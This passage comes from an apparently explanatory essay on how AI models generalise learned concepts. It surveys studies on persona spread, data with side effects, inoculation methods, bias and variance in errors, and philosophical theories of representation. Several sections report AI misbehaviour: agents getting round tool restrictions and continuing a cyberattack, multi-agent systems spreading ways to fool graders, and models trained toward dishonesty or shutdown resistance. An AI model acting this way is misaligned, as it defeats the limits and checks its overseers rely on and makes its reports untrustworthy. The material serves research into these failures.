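Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, asked a narrower question and found a more regular pattern. They trained models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on others, such as cooking or home repairs. They did the same for flattery. If p_in is the rate on the training subject and p_out is the rate on another subject, then approximately

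Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a position on the bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 98% becomes about 2. Suppose α is −1 and β is 0.5. A model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time will then give unsafe advice on the other subject about 16% of the time. If the medical rate rises to 98%, the other rate rises to about 51%.

For each pair of subjects, five models from several families fell close to the same line. The line explained at least 90% of the variation in each of the 14 pairs in the main comparison. It was harder to predict a model that the researchers had left out when fitting the line. In that test, the line explained a median of 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for flattery.

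Most ordinary training choices, including the learning rate and the length of training, moved a model along its line without changing the slope. They reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less of the trained behaviour. Changing only the last three layers lowered the slope for unsafe advice. In the researchers' example, a model trained this way still gave dangerous medical advice but gave safe advice about home repairs. Flattery, however, spread to other subjects almost completely whichever layers changed.

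This pattern is more regular than the one Hunter and colleagues found, partly because Mukherjee and colleagues have an easier task. They predict the same trait on a new subject, already knowing how strongly the model learned it, whereas Hunter and colleagues predict changes in different traits. In both studies, the best predictions rely on first running the training on another model.

### Reading the data in advance

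In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can tell what a dataset will do to a model before it is used for training. They used automated searches to produce 6,575 small datasets, each of which made a small Qwen model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting as if it lived in the nineteenth century. Many of the datasets looked like ordinary training data. One consisted of everyday questions and answers, yet the model trained on it apologised repeatedly when criticised.

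The researchers showed some of the datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked which of the eight behaviours each would produce. The participants were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many datasets produced several of the behaviours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time.

Both scores are hard to interpret because 67% of the datasets in this test made the model more likely to resist shutdown. Anyone who gave that answer every time would have done slightly better than the human participants, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave it often. However, this does not fully explain GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage over people. When only the behaviour that each dataset was designed to produce counts as correct, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57% and the participants 21%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

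The effects mostly depend on the data and not on quirks of the first model, since 72% of the datasets had their effect on each of five other models. Chance also matters, because some datasets lost their effect when the researchers repeated the training. Betley, Cocola and colleagues had seen the same in their own experiments.

The problem can arise without anyone searching for such data. Ye and colleagues cite a business-skills dataset that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic later found that the dataset had made the model more dishonest, and left that part of the training out of the next version. Murray and colleagues, as summarised by Hunter and colleagues, traced other surprising behaviours to incidental patterns in the data used to turn a base model into an assistant. These included links between an answer's format and its content, and requests that always used similar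 wording. Such patterns are proxies, like a hospital's metal token on an X-ray.

### Teaching only the narrow concept

One remedy is to add examples that separate the narrow concept from the broad one, such as ordinary helpful answers on other subjects. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which a little further training on harmless examples greatly reduced misalignment, even when the examples came from a single unrelated subject. Stopping training early is less promising because, in their own experiments, the model's preference for harmful answers kept growing as it got better at the coding task.

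In *inoculation prompting*, developers instruct the model to behave badly during training and remove the instruction afterwards. This helps because an example has little effect on a model that already predicts it, which is also why the Waterbirds network was slow to learn about birds. Suppose the model gives each word of a harmful answer a probability of 0.1, and the instruction raises this to 0.9. The push from each word, 1 − *p*, falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so training on the answer does less to make the model harmful in general. The coding examples in which a user asked for flaws may have been harmless for the same reason.

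Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, report that the method cut emergent misalignment by 75–90% when Anthropic researchers used it in reinforcement learning, where models had learned to cheat on their tasks. They also list its drawbacks:

- It needs an instruction that actually makes the model show the unwanted behaviour, which fails if the model refuses or doesn't yet have the ability.
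- In reinforcement learning, the instruction can lead the model to try more bad strategies.
- It can suppress wanted behaviour as well.
- The unwanted behaviour can return when a later prompt resembles the training instruction.

In tests by Riché and colleagues, telling a model that it was *not* a malicious, evil assistant could make it misbehave, because the sentence shared so many words with the original instruction. Such a model has learned a concept narrower than general malice, but the concept depends on the prompt's wording instead of its subject.

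Riché and colleagues replace the instruction with an *inoculation adapter*, a small set of extra weights. They first train the adapter to produce only the unwanted behaviour. They then freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the real task before discarding the first. In one experiment, the task data were dangerous recommendations about extreme sports, translated into French. As intended, the model largely learned to answer in French without becoming misaligned.

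In another experiment, every training answer was in French encoded with a cipher. Models trained with inoculation adapters learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the training data contained no unencoded French. An instruction could not have done this, because the model had not learned the cipher before training.

Across nine experiments, the adapters gave the best observed trade-offs between keeping wanted behaviour and removing unwanted behaviour, but the results were too uncertain to show how much better they were. The basic version removed the most unwanted behaviour but lost more wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting did. It created no new hidden triggers in three experiments where inoculation prompting created several. More elaborate versions kept more of the wanted behaviour but brought back some triggers. A frozen adapter with random weights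 had almost no benefit, so the adapter has to encode the unwanted behaviour for the method to work.

*Concept ablation* removes the broad concept from the model's activity during training. If a single direction *v* of length 1 represents the concept, each list of activations *h* becomes

h − (v · h) v

which leaves nothing along that direction for the training to use. Earlier work found that this can substantially reduce emergent misalignment. In the comparison by Riché and colleagues, it did worse on average than the inoculation adapters. It also requires researchers to find the right direction first, and truth directions that change between layers and tasks suggest that this may be difficult.

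A method that passes one test on new questions may fail another, as the hidden triggers show. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, found a similar problem in a simpler task. They fine-tuned models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven unfamiliar datasets. After they controlled for accuracy on familiar data, better performance on one unfamiliar dataset could accompany better or worse performance on another, depending on the model.

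### When the training data were bad

Goal misgeneralisation requires correct feedback during training, so whether the insecure-code model is an example depends on what its designers wanted. Betley and colleagues wanted insecure code, but only in reply to coding requests. By that standard, all 6,000 examples were correct, and the model generalised from them beyond coding requests. If the designers had wanted a helpful assistant, the flawed code would have been bad feedback, and the case would resemble the boat that circled for points in CoastRunners.

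Even then, the model would have to pursue some other goal competently. Betley and colleagues describe its behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal, and they treat emergent misalignment as a different kind of failure. A model that gives harmful answers a fifth of the time is certainly not pursuing harm single-mindedly. (How often a model repeats the same error is a separate measurement.)

The bird-name model is a clearer candidate. The old names were the right answers to its training questions, and a model can be good or bad at acting like a person from the nineteenth century. It would meet Shah and colleagues' definition if it consistently acted like one when its designers wanted modern answers.

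### Poor stand-ins for ordinary models

Researchers often study narrowly trained models as small, controlled versions of problems that might arise in ordinary training. Minder and colleagues (2025) warn in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that these models may be unrepresentative. They examined 33 such models, including six with emergent misalignment. They ran each model and its original version on random web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first few words.

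The difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the difference corresponded to words such as "stocks" and "investments". An AI agent that could see these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at finding specific details.

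Minder and colleagues suspect that the models overfit because all their training examples share one theme. In effect, such a model always represents its training subject, which could lead it to apply its concepts more widely than it would after more varied training. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the traces but sometimes made the models learn the intended behaviour less well.

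A study that Betley and colleagues cite found that emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the coding examples were insecure. A few bad examples among many good ones may therefore have a much weaker effect, or none. But that threshold applies to one kind of data, and the dataset that made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest was part of much larger and more varied training.

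## Whether frontier models fail consistently or at random

The model fine-tuned on insecure code gave harmful answers a fifth of the time. That average could come from failing on the same fifth of the questions at every attempt, or from failing occasionally on all of them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured which kind of failure dominates in several leading models of 2025 in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They wanted to know whether a model that fails is pursuing the wrong goal or is a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

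### Splitting the error

The researchers gave each model the same question many times and split its average error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the model's answers vary around that average. Suppose a model's code passes a software test with probability *p*, where a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0. The average score is *p*, so the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). They add up to 1 − *p*, the failure rate.

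The study's main measure is the variance divided by the total error. Hägele and colleagues first called it *incoherence* and later *error-incoherence*.

| How often the model passes the test | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| Never | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On a single pass/fail test, the measure equals the pass rate *p*, because the variance, *p*(1 − *p*), divided by the error, 1 − *p*, is *p*. A model that fails at random 1% of the time scores 0.99. For a set of tests, the researchers add up the variances and divide by the sum of the errors. Both of the invented shop's classifiers were right on 80% of the new photographs, but the noisy one scores 0.8 and the colour classifier scores 0.

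The score for the set is 1 − (sum of *q*²) / (sum of *q*), where *q* is the failure rate on each test. It equals the average pass rate when all tests have the same failure rate and is lower otherwise.

The version for multiple-choice questions also depends on whether the wrong answers agree. With squared errors and four options, a model that always picks the same wrong option scores 0, one that spreads its answers evenly over the three wrong options scores 1/3, and one that guesses at random among all four scores 0.5. The main results use a related formula based on logarithms, and the researchers found similar patterns with both.

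Statisticians usually estimate variance by training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each language model fixed and varied only the random sampling of its answers and, on some tests, the worked examples in its prompt. If a model learned a rule because of its random training seed, that rule therefore counts as bias, since the model applies it at every attempt.

### Longer reasoning, more varied errors

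The study tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all of which can reason in writing before they answer. They had at least 30 attempts at each question or task, of three kinds:

- multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge)
- 500 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, which unit tests check automatically
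- questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being shut down

When the researchers grouped questions by how long a model reasoned about them, variance made up more of the error in the groups with longer reasoning. On the software repairs, variance's share of the error rose with the number of actions. In one example, which the researchers chose for its high variance, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked about being disconnected and switched between two answers on almost every attempt.

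Models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. They grouped the attempts by whether the reasoning was longer or shorter than the median. Variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer attempts, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

Deliberately giving a model more room to reason, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced the share of variance in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be more a sign that a model is struggling than a cause of varied errors. This would fit Althoubi's finding that models' wrong answers agree more often when the models reason step by step.

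Averaging several attempts reduced variance and left bias unchanged, as the theory predicts. The researchers collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size. For a test with an 80% pass rate, averaging four attempts would cut the variance from 0.16 to 0.04, equal to the squared bias, so variance's share of the total error would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. An agent can't average its attempts this way after an action that can't be undone, such as deleting a file.

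### Larger models

The effect of model size depended on the experiment. When Qwen3 models answered MMLU questions, variance made up a smaller share of the larger models' error on easy questions. On the hardest questions, that share stayed the same or rose with size, though the results were noisy. Reasoning length predicted the share better than model size did.

For a more controlled test, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate an *optimiser*, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a surface. The surface was

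f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

which is a four-dimensional bowl with its lowest point at b. The matrix A makes it much steeper in some directions than in others. The training data came from 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps, all of the same length, and the models learned to write out each step digit by digit. The researchers then let each model take 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

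Larger models finished with less error, and their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to follow a long path to it. However, the models always chose the most likely digit, so a second run from the same starting point would have taken the same path. The variance here is the scatter between starting points, and it includes errors that would recur every time from one starting point, so the experiment does not show that larger models are less consistent when they repeat a task.

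The study also includes an older survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The second group gave lower coherence rankings to those the first group ranked as more intelligent. These rankings reflect the opinions of eleven people, who may not have meant by "coherence" what the experiments measure.

### The dispute over "incoherence"

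The models date from the summer of 2025, as Hägele and colleagues note in a blog post about the study. Nobody seems to have repeated the measurements on the much stronger models of late 2026.

The fullest criticism is *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by RobertM on the forum LessWrong. RobertM first objects to the paper's use of the word "incoherent", which in ordinary English describes an agent that contradicts itself or can't carry out a plan. Under the paper's measure, a model is highly incoherent if its only error in a thousand attempts is a random slip, and perfectly coherent if it is broken and gives the same answer to every question.

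In a reply to the post, one of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The study did not examine how many errors models make, or whether the errors within a single attempt are related. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* stated that models become more incoherent the longer they reason. The researchers revised it to state that the models' failures become more incoherent. They also added a section on limitations to the blog post and softened some of its claims. The revised paper still predicts that AI systems will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

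RobertM's second objection is that a small amount of bias can still matter. Suppose a model screens a million payments and has a 0.1% chance of getting each one wrong at random, for about 1,000 errors. It also always approves ten fraudulent payments of one kind. Its error-incoherence is about 0.99, yet a criminal who discovered that kind of payment could get it approved every time. The ratio reflects the mix of random and consistent errors but not how much harm each kind does.

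Bias can also arise without a wrong goal. The smallest models in the optimiser experiment had high bias because they lost the path and got stuck, which RobertM describes as a lack of ability, not of "propensity". KataGo's mistakes with rings of stones were systematic for a similar reason. A model hiding a goal would count as biased when it acted on that goal. If it behaved well throughout the tests, it would add nothing to the measured bias or variance.

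RobertM points out that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, the share of error due to variance fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. The revised blog post calls the relationship inconsistent, which fits the data.

A second post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, questions the comparison between longer and shorter attempts. A short plausible argument may support only one or two of the options in a question, while a long one could support almost any of them. Longer attempts would then lead to more varied answers because of the question, whatever model was answering. The post accepts that length and variance are correlated and disputes only what that implies about the models. The experiment with extra room to reason supports this caution,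 because it was the only test that deliberately lengthened the reasoning, and the share of variance mostly fell.

For learned proxies, the choice of tests matters more than any of this. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the designers wanted. The CoinRun agent made the first kind of error, and the CoastRunners boat made the second. The researchers believe the second kind was negligible in their tasks, but they expect it to dominate where designers specify the objective badly. Their benchmarks were also not designed to make a proxy conflict with the intended feature. The CoinRun agent collected the coin on its training levels, so the same measurement there would have shown almost no error.

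### Confident answers from a surname

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) deliberately created a proxy and measured how well existing methods detect the errors it causes. They invented 20,000 people and gave each one six facts, such as a birth city and an employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the associated fact, and otherwise the fact was random. The researchers trained small language models on facts about half of the people and kept the rest for testing.

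They then tried several detectors of *hallucinations*, which are plausible but false or unsupported answers. Some detectors used the model's uncertainty about its words, and others used its activations, as truth probes do. Some worked well when ρ was 0, but most did poorly when it was 0.9. Training the models to say "I don't know" about strangers also became less effective as ρ rose, and models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million. A model that has learned the surname rule can use it to produce a definite answer for a stranger, so it has little uncertainty about that answer.

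A theorem in the same study shows why a confidence threshold fails. Suppose the labels are 99% predictable in one region of inputs and random in another. With labels of +1 and −1, the average label in the predictable region is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, or −0.98. Wang and colleagues prove that certain models which fit every training example and still generalise will give answers with a magnitude close to 0.98 throughout that region, even on unseen inputs. Any threshold below 0.98 therefore accepts those answers, including the 1% that are wrong, which have about the same confidence as the rest. A model that memorised its examples without learning any pattern would avoid this problem but be useless on new inputs. The proof covers kernel regression, a simple type of model that approximates very wide neural networks.

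The researchers also tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open-weight models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Nobody knows ρ for real training data, so they estimated the strength of an association from Wikipedia:

(articles that mention the subjects of both question and answer) / (articles that mention either)

If 40 articles mention one subject, 60 mention the other and 20 mention both, then 80 mention at least one, and the ratio is 20/80, or 0.25. As this ratio rose, the models' ten answers to a question agreed more often, and the models rated their confidence higher.

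Some of that agreement may have come from correct answers, since strong associations are often true. The detectors provide better evidence. On the two open-weight models, they became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones as the association grew stronger, and most were barely better than chance for the strongest associations. The Wikipedia count can't prove that an association caused any particular mistake, because the researchers did not alter it as they had altered the surnames. But a detector that relies on disagreement among ten answers will miss a mistake that the model makes all ten times.

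### Getting round a restriction

Some failures of current agents also seem to point in one direction. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that its Claude models took:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- reaching data that required an access token or a fee
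- using link-shortening services to get round the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but cut off live web access in its internal evaluations.

"Finish the task" and "finish the task within the limits" call for the same behaviour until an obstacle appears, so Claude's response to an obstacle can show which rule it is following. The incidents suggest that Claude sometimes follows the first rule. They do not establish how often, because a collection of unintended actions leaves out the times Claude met a restriction and stopped. Without those cases, nobody can calculate a variance or tell a strong tendency from a rare slip.

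An earlier test by Anthropic comes closer to an experiment. Claude models had taken harmful actions during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic edited the record of one incident to add clearer signs that it was real, then gave it to Claude Mythos 5. The model continued the attack even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm, so uncertainty about whether the situation was real can't fully explain its behavior. Anthropic also found that, apart from some attempts to end the task, the models never stopped working on their exercises to pursue anything else. This looks more like excessive commitment to the task than a hidden goal.

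### Agents that copy one another

Errors can also become consistent because agents share them. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open mathematics problems. After they had correctly solved 37, one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through the agents' shared library and messages, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved.

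*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this kind of spread in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass. Some agents could read a record of their teammates' work, which labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests.

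| Situation of the agent | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| The record held only honest work | 4% |
| The record held an accepted cheat | 94% |
| The record held a cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| An AI reviewer had judged the cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| New problem and empty record, after an accepted cheat earlier in the conversation | 70% |
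| New problem and empty record, after an empty record earlier in the conversation | 32% |

These figures come from several experiments with one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Error-incoherence can't exceed the rate of success. If we treat the agents in each row as repeated attempts at the same tasks, it could be as high as 0.93 for agents working alone, but no higher than 0.06 for agents that saw an accepted cheat. The weights and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases, so whether a model errs at random or consistently can depend on what it has just read.

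Vaid offers two explanations. The label "accepted" may work as permission, or the record may show agents a method that works. The label matters even when there is no cheat to copy, since 30 of 68 agents cheated when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. But many agents also copied rejected cheats, which fits the second explanation better.

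In networks of 256 agents where the record carried no labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when there were no warnings, and two warnings cut this to 2 of 80. But once the record had labelled a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

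Copying can undo the benefit of using several agents. If five agents each cheat 7% of the time, independently, the chance that a majority cheats is about 0.3%, and the chance that at least one does is about 30%. If the others then see a cheating agent's work marked as accepted and copy it 94% of the time, the chance that a majority cheats also rises to about 30%.

The results may not apply to every model or task. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. Several other models also copied accepted cheats, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. None of the 3,055 agents in the large networks cheated on a second problem, so the habit does not always carry over.

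### What repeated sampling can find

Sampling the same model repeatedly reveals variance even when nobody knows the right answer. If a model gives four different answers to a question with only one right answer, at least three are wrong. Measuring bias does require the right answer, and without it ten identical answers might come from knowledge or from a proxy. Ten samples can also miss variance, since a model that gives some other answer 26% of the time will still give the same answer ten times in a row about one time in 20.

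More attempts would make the estimate of variance more precise, but they would not expose a proxy on an input where it agrees with the intended feature. The shop's staff would have to show their classifier a white cup to find out that it relies on colour. Researchers can test a language model by changing a person's surname in a question, keeping the other facts the same, and checking whether the answer changes. Repeated sampling then helps distinguish a model that follows the surname every time from one whose answers vary at random.

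The same applies to an agent's surroundings. If the researchers had sampled Vaid's agents one at a time, they would have measured a cheating rate of about 7%, however many attempts they made. They found the 94% rate by changing what the agents could read.

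## What decides which things a learned concept covers

Moving a coin or changing a surname shows what a model does in a new case. We can call the result a mistake only if there is some fact about what the model's concept covers. Philosophers have long disagreed about what determines this for concepts in minds, and several have applied their theories to neural networks.

### A cow on a dark night

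Someone sees a cow on a dark night and thinks "horse". The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked what makes this a mistake. If the thought is about horses because horses cause it, then it should also be about the cows that cause it on dark nights. It would then mean "horse or cow on a dark night", and the thinker would be right. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem* because this meaning contains an "or".

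In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, John and Steve apply the problem to research on the insides of neural networks. Researchers often look for a pattern of activity that appears when and only when an image contains a horse. But if a network mistakes some cows for horses, its real horse pattern will appear for those cows too. Judged by correlation alone, the pattern would seem to mean something broader than "horse".

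More data would not help, because the broader concept always fits at least as well. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, writes this as

P(C₁ or C₂ | R) ≥ P(C₁ | R)

where R is the internal state and C₁ and C₂ are two conditions in the world. Suppose the pattern appears 100 times, for 90 horses and ten cows in the dark. Given the pattern, the probability of a horse is 0.9, and the probability of "horse or cow in the dark" is 1.

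The same question arises for the CoinRun agent, which ran past the coin to the end of the level. Its goal may have been the coin, in which case it went to the wrong place, or the right-hand end of the level, in which case it succeeded. Both goals are consistent with all 100,000 training levels.

### Grue and quus

Nelson Goodman described a general form of the problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims imply different colors for emeralds first examined later.

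Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. Let *bleen* mean blue if examined before the date, and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise", which mentions the date too.

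In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke raised the problem for the rules people follow. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit addition, but they also fit an operation that Kripke called *quus*:

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

The fact that a person would answer 125 to 68 + 57 doesn't explain why 125 is right and 5 is wrong, because some people make the same mistake every time. If whatever a person would say were right, someone who always forgets to carry would be correctly following a different rule instead of adding badly.

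Systematic errors therefore raise this problem more sharply than random ones. The coin agent's behaviour fits the rule "go to the coin if it is at the far right, and otherwise go to the far right anyway", which has the same form as quus. If the agent missed the coin at random, we could not credit it with a rule like this, except by listing its misses. Behaviour in training fits too many rules to determine what a concept covers, so a theory of what it covers has to appeal to something else.

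### What causes the state

The simplest theories appeal to causes. In an early version by Fred Dretske, an internal state N indicates a feature F if, during learning, N appears only when F is present, so that P(F | N) = 1. A mistake happens later, when N appears in a new environment without F. Although this theory seems to suit a model that learns in one setting and fails in another, it doesn't settle whether the agent's state represented the coin or the right-hand end of the level. Both were present in every training level, so the state indicated both perfectly.

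The strict version of Dretske's condition also rules out mistakes during learning, but real learners make them, as Buckner (2022) points out in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*. Dretske later accepted less than perfect correlation, but then too many features qualify as what a state represents. The state that makes a bird peck might indicate a housefly, a fly, prey, or a small, dark, moving speck, each to a different degree.

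Fodor's own solution was to look at how the causes depend on each other. Cows on dark nights trigger "horse" thoughts only because horses do. If horses stopped triggering them, cows would stop too, but horses would still trigger them if cows didn't. By this test, the agent's goal is the right-hand end, since it still runs right when the coin is elsewhere. It learned to run right because of coins, but Fodor's test concerns how the causes depend on each other now. Critics object that the theory doesn't explain the dependence, but its defenders can reply that the dependence only has to exist.

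### What training selected

According to *teleosemantics*, a representation's content depends on its function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived, so pumping is its function. A heart that stops still has that function but fails to perform it. Similarly, a pattern in a network could have the function of indicating horses if training strengthened it because it indicated horses, even though it sometimes appears in response to cows.

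The standard test case is a frog that snaps at flies and also at small dark pellets. Fodor objected that if flies and little black things had always coincided in the frog's past, natural selection could not have favored snapping at one over snapping at the other. Shea replies that selection is a causal process, and frogs survived because what they caught was nutritious, not because it was small and black. He adds that arbitrary "or" properties rarely explain anything, which counts against the view that a concept covers "horse or cow on a dark night".

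The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, but if Shea's reply is correct, the agent's goal would still be the coin. The game gave points for touching the coin and none for reaching the wall, so coins explain why training strengthened the agent's behaviour. Running past the coin would then be a failure by the agent's own standard.

Karen Neander, another teleosemanticist, ties content to what a creature can detect. On her view, a frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a pellet, because it cannot tell flies from pellets. By the same reasoning, the coin agent's goal would be the right-hand end, because coins have so little influence on the agent. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined similar creatures, called *kimus*, that like the red of the setting sun and climb hills at dusk to see it, which happens to keep them away from the *snorfs* that hunt in the valleys. Pietroski's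 intuition is that kimus represent redness, since they have no way to detect snorfs. Shea thinks that, if kimus are simple enough, they represent the snorf-free direction.

If an agent's goal is by definition whatever training rewarded, then an agent trained with a correct reward cannot have the wrong goal, and goal misgeneralisation is impossible. Shea's framework avoids this problem by distinguishing instructions about an outcome ("get sugar") from instructions about the means ("move the right hand there"). The coin agent may contain only the second kind, a state with the content "move right", although its task is to reach coins. It would then carry out its instruction perfectly and fail at its task, which seems to me the most accurate short description of what happened.

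Another objection to historical theories uses Donald Davidson's thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact copy of a person. This "Swampman" has no past, so by a historical theory its thoughts are about nothing. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, discuss what this means for AI systems, which did not evolve. Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first, but holds that it would soon gain some by interacting with the world and learning from feedback. Training can give an AI system a history of that kind. But an untrained network that happened to start with the same weights as the coin agent would play identically and, by this theory, have no goal until it had built up its own history.

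### Errors that a learner can correct

Buckner looks to the learner's future rather than its past to decide what a concept covers. Suppose a state N currently responds to a bundle of features F in environment E. Its *forward-looking content* is the property F⁺ that the learner's own error correction would probably lead N to indicate better in E, if it changed N at all. Someone who mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck expects quacking and feathers, notices that they are missing, and learns to pay more attention to the quacking. The concept was therefore about ducks even when it responded to decoys. Frogs that never learn to stop snapping at pellets have no content of this kind.

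The spheres agent, which kept following a bad guide despite the penalties, resembles the frog. The coin agent did not learn during its test levels, so it too lacks forward-looking content there. If its training continued with coins in random places, its rewards would probably push it towards the coin, but in the old levels it would keep succeeding and would not change. The agent's content therefore depends on which environment we count as E, and the theory gives designers no basis for choosing one.

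Buckner answers three other objections. The first is that the theory seems circular, because it defines content by the correction of errors and an error as a failure to match the content. The second is that it seems to let the future cause the present. Buckner replies that the learner only needs to know that it expected quacking and heard none, not where its concept is heading. The third is that the theory seems to count every change as an improvement, but a bad change produces more failed predictions and is unlikely to last.

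A reader who commented on the dialogue by John and Steve suggests a simpler test. Seeing a cow as a horse is a mistake if it leads to bad predictions, for instance about what a flashlight will reveal. Someone who confidently expects a horse was wrong, but someone who thinks brown fur and black-and-white patches are equally likely may have the concept "horse or cow in the dark" rather than "horse".

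This test clearly shows that the coin agent's critic was wrong, because it estimated high reward near the end wall when the coin was elsewhere. The actor only chooses moves and predicts nothing, so it cannot be wrong in this way. Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that failed predictions correct false beliefs but not goals. Theories based on prediction error therefore work better for a concept such as "duck" than for a goal.

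### What people use the system for

A hammer is for driving nails because people make and use it for that. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that AI systems get their functions the same way. A system has the *deployment function* of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A component's function is whatever it contributes to the system's function.

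The proposal readily explains chatbot errors. Suppose a language model writes that the Earth is flat. That may be a good prediction of the next words in some document. But if people use the model to answer factual questions, the sentence is an error, and a component that should have carried the correct information has malfunctioned.

The philosopher C. Hurshman objects that engineers cannot intend the parts of a neural network to do anything, because they do not know what those parts do. The reply is an analogy with Roman concrete, which resists seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. Forming the plates is the minerals' function because the plates help the concrete survive there.

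On this theory, the coin agent fails when it misses a coin because its designers built it to get coins. If someone else used the same agent to race to the end of each level, running past a coin would count as a success, even though the agent's weights were unchanged. A defender could accept this, since the theory is about artefacts, and whether an artefact works depends on what people want from it. The argument for the theory is that researchers usually want to explain how a model performs at its present use. But users' purposes don't help predict where the agent will go next.

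### Labels and interpreters

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue that it is a mistake to look for content in a network's calculations. They start from *externalism*, the view that what people mean depends partly on things outside their heads. In Kripke's account of names, for example, parents name a baby, other people pick up the name, and someone far along the chain can use it to refer to that person while knowing almost nothing about them.

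Cappelen and Dever's main example is SmartCredit, a fictional program that labels loan applicants as high or low risk. Its programmers trained it on cases that people had labelled and scored it by how well it matched the labels. Cappelen and Dever suggest that this anchors its output to the property of being high risk, much as a naming ceremony anchors a name, even though SmartCredit has never named anything.

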